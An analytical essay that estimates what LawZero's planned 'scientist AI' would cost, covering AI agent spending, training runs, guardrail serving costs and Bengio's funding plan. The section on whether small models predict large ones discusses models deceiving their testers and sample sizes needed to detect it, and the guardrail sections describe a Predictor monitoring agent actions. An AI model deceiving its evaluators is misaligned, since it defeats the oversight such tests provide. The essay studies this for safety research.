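AI agents now do part of a researcher's job. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used US$2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that is US$552,000 per researcher, or about C$77 million for 100 researchers. One year at that rate would use 26% of LawZero's public commitment and cost more than five times the payroll at the job board's rates.

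Neely (2026) reports in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value exceeded the monthly cost of employees, excluding stock, for the first time.

AI assistance costs OpenAI and Anthropic less than their list prices, because they give up computing time when they use their own models but don't pay the retail markup. A nonprofit such as LawZero would have to pay something close to the list price to use those models, and it would be paying its competitors.

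Low salaries also make spending on AI harder to justify. A researcher who costs C$143,000 a year costs about US$450 per working day. Spending another US$2,400 a day on AI for that researcher would pay for itself only if it added as much output as five more researchers. At Anthropic's average cost of about US$5,600 per person per working day, the same spending would only have to make each person 43% more productive. LawZero would probably do better to hire more people and ration the best models, except where it needs skills it can't afford to hire.

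A nonprofit could also save by limiting its AI use to a tenth of the OpenAI median, which would cost about C$8 million a year for 100 researchers. Open-weight models could handle routine coding more cheaply. Neely points out that an organization can cut its AI use in an afternoon, which it can't do with wages. That makes AI spending a safer commitment than wages for a nonprofit whose funding may arrive late, although the work would slow down as soon as the spending was cut.

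How much labor AI agents can replace depends on the task. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Researchers still have to choose the tasks and find the failures. LawZero's researchers also have to invent training methods that nobody has published, so agents have little to copy.

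### Why cheap training needs expensive engineers

Efficient training needs fewer chips but more engineering. DeepSeek has published its methods, but someone still has to make them work on a different cluster, find out why chips are idle and recover when a run fails. DeepSeek's chips averaged 35% of their top speed when training V3, while Thomson's appear to have averaged only about 7%.

Doubling this percentage, called utilization, halves the cost of a given amount of computation. Suppose LawZero spends C$40 million a year on compute at 15% utilization, and five specialists raise it to 30%. The same computation would then cost C$20 million. Even at Anthropic's average pay, the five would cost C$8.9 million a year, so hiring them would save LawZero a net C$11 million a year. If LawZero spent only C$10 million a year on compute, the improvement would save C$5 million, less than the specialists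 would cost.

Companies pay engineers so much partly because an efficiency gain saves more money the more compute a company has. An engineer who made Anthropic's compute 1% more efficient would save it about US$100 million a quarter, enough to pay more than 300 average employees. The same engineer would save LawZero only a small fraction of that, because LawZero has far less compute. LawZero therefore can't rationally match Anthropic's offer, even though the engineer would make its own training cheaper.

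This weakens the case that efficiency gains will let small laboratories catch up. A laboratory that can't hire people to implement the latest methods won't get the savings until free software includes those methods or a cloud provider offers them as a service. The delay would cost LawZero little in small experiments but much more in a full-scale run, where low utilization could waste tens of millions of dollars.

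## What would scientist AI cost at each level of ambition?

LawZero could use less than half of its Canadian and German funding to pay for small demonstration models and for retraining an existing open-weight model. Training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 from scratch might cost as little as a quarter of that funding or well over the full amount. A frontier model would cost at least US$4 billion, about 20 times what the two governments have promised.

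### Four final training runs

A single formula gives the cost of any final run:

cost = FLOP / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of an H100's top speed.

The first programme trains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The second continues training an open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters on another trillion tokens, five times as many as Thomson Reuters used. The third trains a model from scratch with as much compute as was used for V3, and the fourth with as much as was used for Grok 4.

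The price of US$2 per chip-hour, which makes these runs look very cheap, is out of date. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes chip rents rising this year while AI answers get cheaper. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised rent in mid-October was US$3.53, compared with US$2.74 in an index of actual deals. The low estimates below use the US$2.74 price. The high estimates use the advertised price and assume that the chips run at 15% of their top speed, the lower end of the range that Denain and Wu use for pretraining.

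| Final run | FLOP | At US$2 an hour | Late 2026, low | Late 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from scratch | 8.4 × 10²² | US$0.12 million | US$0.16 million | US$0.56 million |
| Continued training | 2.2 × 10²³ | US$0.31 million | US$0.42 million | US$1.5 million |
| V3-size model from scratch | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | US$4.6 million | US$6.3 million | US$22 million |
| Grok 4-size model from scratch | 5 × 10²⁶ | US$694 million | US$951 million | US$3.3 billion |

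These estimates depend more on how well LawZero's engineers use the chips than on which generation it rents. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and Thomson Reuters appears to have paid about US$5 an hour for each B200. If B200s ran at 40% of top speed, the low estimates would fall by about a fifth. At 7%, which Thomson Reuters's chips seem to have averaged, the same estimates would more than quadruple.

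Grok 4's training run may no longer be the largest. If training compute has kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, the largest run would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost US$9.5 billion at the transaction price.

The available spending data suggests a smaller figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, when the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart may miss recent runs, and it spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life instead of using rental prices. If half of OpenAI's US$50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to research and development, the share Epoch AI estimates for 2025, and 9.6% of that half goes to final runs, as in 2024, OpenAI will spend US$2.4 billion on final runs this year. At the transaction price, that buys about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP across all the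 models it releases. The estimates below therefore use US$951 million as the low cost of a frontier run and US$2.4 billion as the high cost.

### What the final run leaves out

The next table adds the other development costs, in millions of US dollars. The estimate for experiments is 3.4 to 9.4 times the cost of the final run, to match the shares found at MiniMax and OpenAI. For contextualization, the low figure is the cost if a small model marks only the exceptions, and the high figure is the cost if a model of V3's size rewrites everything. The frontier programme has 100 trillion tokens to process.

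Each staff member in the first three programmes costs US$103,000 a year in the low case, based on the job board's pay ranges for LawZero, and US$178,000 in the high case, based on AISI's pay. For the frontier programme, the low case uses AISI's pay and the high case uses Anthropic's average of US$1.28 million. Evaluation requires ten more people, or 50 at the frontier, plus a sum equal to their pay for computing and outside testers. The team sizes are guesses, informed by the three dozen people behind Thomson and the roughly 200 behind V3.

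| | Small model | Continued training | V3-size model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, low case | 15 people, 1 year | 36 people, 1 year | 100 people, 2 years | 300 people, 2 years |
| Team, high case | 40 people, 2 years | 100 people, 2 years | 200 people, 3 years | 500 people, 2 years |
| Final run | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–1.5 | 6–22 | 951–2,400 |
| Experiments | 0.6–5 | 1.4–14 | 21–205 | 3,250–22,600 |
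| Contextualization | 0.1–2 | 0.04–1 | 0.6–14 | 4–98 |
| Staff | 1.5–14 | 4–36 | 21–107 | 107–1,280 |
| Evaluation | 2–7 | 2–7 | 4–11 | 36–256 |
| **Total** | **4–29** | **8–59** | **53–359** | **4,350–26,600** |

Thomson Reuters's estimate of US$40 million for its whole project falls within the range for continued training, which is some evidence that the method isn't badly wrong.

People account for roughly three-quarters of the cost of the two smaller programmes, and the final run for about 5% or less. A method that halved all the computing would save about 9% of the small model's low cost estimate. In the frontier programme, experiments account for 75% to 85% of the cost, and the same method would save almost half. The V3-size model falls in between. Its experiments and people cost about the same in the low case, and experiments cost more in the high case.

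These totals hold only if a Predictor needs no more compute than a language model. If it needed five times as much, the low total for the small model would rise from US$4 million to US$7 million, a small increase for LawZero. The low total for a frontier model would rise from about US$4 billion to US$21 billion.

LawZero's public funding is worth at most US$216 million. In the high case, the separate costs of the two smaller programmes add up to US$88 million, but running both would cost less because they could share staff and rewritten text. The remaining US$128 million would cover a V3-size model only if its cost fell in the lower part of its range.

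### The cost of serving users

A guardrail has to run all day, which adds a running cost that a research model without users doesn't have. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, and a Predictor with 37 billion active parameters reads 2,000 new tokens to check each one. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one check takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If chips are again a third as efficient at this as in training, and each costs US$2.74 an hour, the checks cost about US$4 a day per agent.

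Hypotheses add to this cost. If the Explainer writes 16 sets of hypotheses, each 200 tokens long, for each of two harm estimates, and the Predictor reads them all, an action takes 12,800 more tokens. Doing this for one action in 20 brings the daily cost per agent to about US$6, and doing it for every action brings it to US$31. Guarding 1,000 agents would cost between US$2 million and US$11 million a year. Guarding 100,000 would cost at least US$200 million a year, almost as much as the whole Canadian and German commitment.

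LawZero could avoid that bill by letting companies run the guardrail on their own chips. The expense would be modest for them, since OpenAI's median researcher uses US$2,400 of AI a day at list prices and US$31 is little more than 1% of that. But the US$31 assumes a Predictor of V3's size. If the guardrail had to be as large as the biggest American models, which DeepSeek's founder put at 800 billion active parameters, it would cost between US$120 and US$680 per agent per day.

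Serving an agent to the public would cost much more. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2026 commitment as roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies about US$17 billion in 2025. Half of that, spread over around a billion users, is about US$8 per user. Most of them ask a chatbot occasional questions, so serving someone who leaves an agent working for hours would cost far more.

The cost per answer is falling. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of compute grew about 1.8-fold. A Predictor would get much of this gain, since it can use the same chips and much of the same software, but its competitors get it too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier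 transformative technology. That would make an ordinary scientist AI cheap to run but hard to charge much for.

Phillips argues that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. Anthropic's accounts look healthier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of US$16.3 billion against that expense in the first half of the year. Downing reported that less than a third of the compute went to serving customers, so revenue was more than five times the cost of serving them. If scientist AI ever attracted paying users on similar terms, their payments could cover that cost. LawZero would still need outside money to develop the system first.

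### Bengio's funding plan

Bengio described a similar sequence of costs to 80,000 Hours in April 2026. The public money had not yet arrived, but he expected to have hundreds of millions soon. He called that "peanuts" beside the leading companies' budgets but enough for a proof of concept. It would pay for LawZero to train small models from scratch and retrain larger ones. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

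The estimates above support both parts of this claim. Hundreds of millions is generous for the two kinds of experiment he described, and leaves room for failed attempts or a larger model. "Billions" is right for the frontier, though that could mean 4 billion or 27 billion.

Bengio doesn't expect LawZero to raise the billions itself. The demonstration is supposed to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists that the method makes AI more honest without making it less capable, so that they would pay for the full-scale version. Wiblin compared this with GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, which was of little use in 2018 but showed that the approach worked and drew people into the field. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan.

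The comparison is encouraging about costs, because the cost of OpenAI's final training run rose from about US$43,000 for GPT-2 to up to US$100 million for GPT-4 in four years. But each of those models could do things the previous one couldn't, and investors could imagine selling them. A small scientist AI would demonstrate honesty without being more capable, which is harder to sell.

Bengio wants LawZero to follow an "anytime" plan, so that it has something useful to offer whenever time runs out and something with stronger guarantees if it has more time. The software for contextualizing data would come first. Engineers would decide how to label each data source as a whole, so nobody would have to check statements one by one. An early guardrail would come next, then the agent.

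### Whether small models predict large ones

A 7-billion-parameter model could pass an honesty test only because it is too weak to deceive anyone. The Predictor and the ordinary model it is compared with would then both look honest.

Even if small models deceive, they might do it too rarely to measure easily. Suppose the ordinary model deceives its testers in 5% of cases and the Predictor in 1%. LawZero would need to run about 280 tests on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.5% and 0.1%, it would need about 2,900 on each.

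Retraining a larger model solves this problem because a larger model has more deception to remove, but the proof doesn't apply to a retrained model. So neither experiment tests a large model trained from scratch, which is what Bengio wants someone else to fund.

He answers that theory covers the gap. The proof sets conditions on how LawZero trains the Predictor, and a larger network can meet them as well as a small one. He also points out that the new objective resembles pretraining, which already works well at scale. These are good reasons to expect honesty to carry over to larger models if the proof's assumptions hold. But the proof doesn't address how capable the Predictor would be, so nearly all the evidence that a full-scale version would be worth its price has to come from the small models.

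They can supply some. Let k be the number of times more compute a Predictor needs than an equally capable language model, and suppose it changes with the size of the run as

k(C) = k₀ × (C/C₀)ˢ.

Suppose LawZero finds that k₀ is 2 for the small model, and its experiments can only narrow s to between −0.05 and 0.05. A Grok 4-size run uses about 6,000 times as much compute as the small model, so k could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 at that scale. The final run alone would cost between US$1.2 billion and US$2.9 billion to match a language model of that size. A funder might accept that range, but probably not based on results from one small model.

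This is the best argument for spending the rest of the money on a V3-size model. The model would trail the frontier by years and attract few users, but the remaining jump in compute would be 150-fold instead of 6,000-fold. With the same uncertainty about s, a k of 2 at that size would narrow the range to between 1.6 and 2.6. If LawZero managed to meet the proof's conditions, this would also be the first fairly large model to satisfy them.

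### Whether anyone would pay for the rest

Money is not the main obstacle for a leading company. The low estimate of the total cost of a frontier model is US$4.35 billion. If OpenAI puts half of its US$50 billion into research compute this year, that total would be about 17% of its research compute spending. A company that already knows how to train large models could skip many of the experiments, and the final training run alone would cost about 4% of that spending.

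Companies' attention is scarcer. Wiblin told Bengio that companies moving at a frenetic pace might not have the capacity to consider even very good results from LawZero. Bengio shared the concern. He thought the companies could consider the results but might not, and that LawZero's best response was to make the evidence strong enough.

He also replies that a guardrail is an addition to what companies already do, so they can adopt it without changing how they train their agents. He adds that if the public becomes more worried about AI, governments may regulate or strengthen liability, which would make safer methods worth paying for. The first reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on politics. But adopting a guardrail is a much smaller step than paying to train a frontier scientist AI, and a company that was happy with the guardrail might see no need to go further.

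Bengio also said that most companies would choose a system that was both safe and capable if they could have one. Wiblin replied, "Depending on the cost." Phillips describes a sharp fall in AI shares this year and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the businesses that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Companies under this financial pressure will be reluctant to double their compute for a guardrail as large as their agent.

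Governments are the other possible buyers, and Bengio prefers them. If ten of them split the low total for a frontier model, each would pay US$435 million, about four times the average contribution from Canada and Germany. He thinks such a coalition could use a safer kind of AI to bargain with the great powers. Wiblin thought that countries such as Canada, the UK and Australia would struggle to compete with the leading companies using the same approach but might have a chance with a different one. He also worried that a coalition could use its AI to oppress everyone else, or that one member could seize control of it. Bengio would start with democracies and bind them to written commitments, which seems sensible, though the commitments would take time to negotiate.

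Any large funder would probably want some control in return. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). LawZero will find it harder to insulate itself from a company or coalition that pays 20 times as much as all its present backers combined.

### Whether it would arrive too late

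According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the critics' main practical objection is about timing. Matching the leading models is expensive and they keep improving quickly, so by the time scientist AI was ready it might no longer make a difference.

Waiting for a demonstration makes the full-scale model more expensive. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and rental prices stay the same, a run that costs US$951 million today would have to cost US$4.8 billion in a year to stay equally competitive, and US$24 billion in two. If chips gave 30% more computation per dollar each year, the two-year figure would still be US$14 billion. In April, Bengio spoke of speeding up LawZero's work over "the coming year or two". By late November, LawZero had listed no results from either kind of experiment. If it had convincing results at the end of 2027, funders would still have to agree to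 pay, and building the full-scale model would then take perhaps two years.

Bengio was asked what would happen if the work didn't come fast enough. He said that he saw no better path and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was too high to do nothing about. That is a reason to try something, but it doesn't show that scientist AI is the best option. Wiblin argued for working on existing systems instead. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%, and fixing the worst problems in today's AI would lower it to 10%. Those fixes would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, and a perfect method that removed the remaining risk would cut it by only 10 more.

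Bengio answered that people should do both. On Wiblin's numbers, that is reasonable even for someone who doubts that scientist AI will be ready in time. If scientist AI had a one-in-ten chance of working in time, it would reduce the risk of disaster by one percentage point on average, for less than 1% of the money OpenAI has committed to compute this year. The argument is weaker if LawZero hires researchers who would otherwise be fixing today's systems, because those researchers are scarcer than money.

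The costs support Bengio's decision to start with the guardrail. Once LawZero had a working method and a contextualized dataset, it could retrain each new open-weight model for perhaps US$0.4 million to US$1.5 million in computing, plus the cost of testing. The guardrail would then trail the frontier by the few months that open models do, plus the time needed to retrain and test it. It would fall further behind only if open models did, or if their developers stopped releasing them. A frontier model trained from scratch couldn't reuse open models in this way, so the objection that scientist AI will come too late applies mainly to the plan to replace agents.
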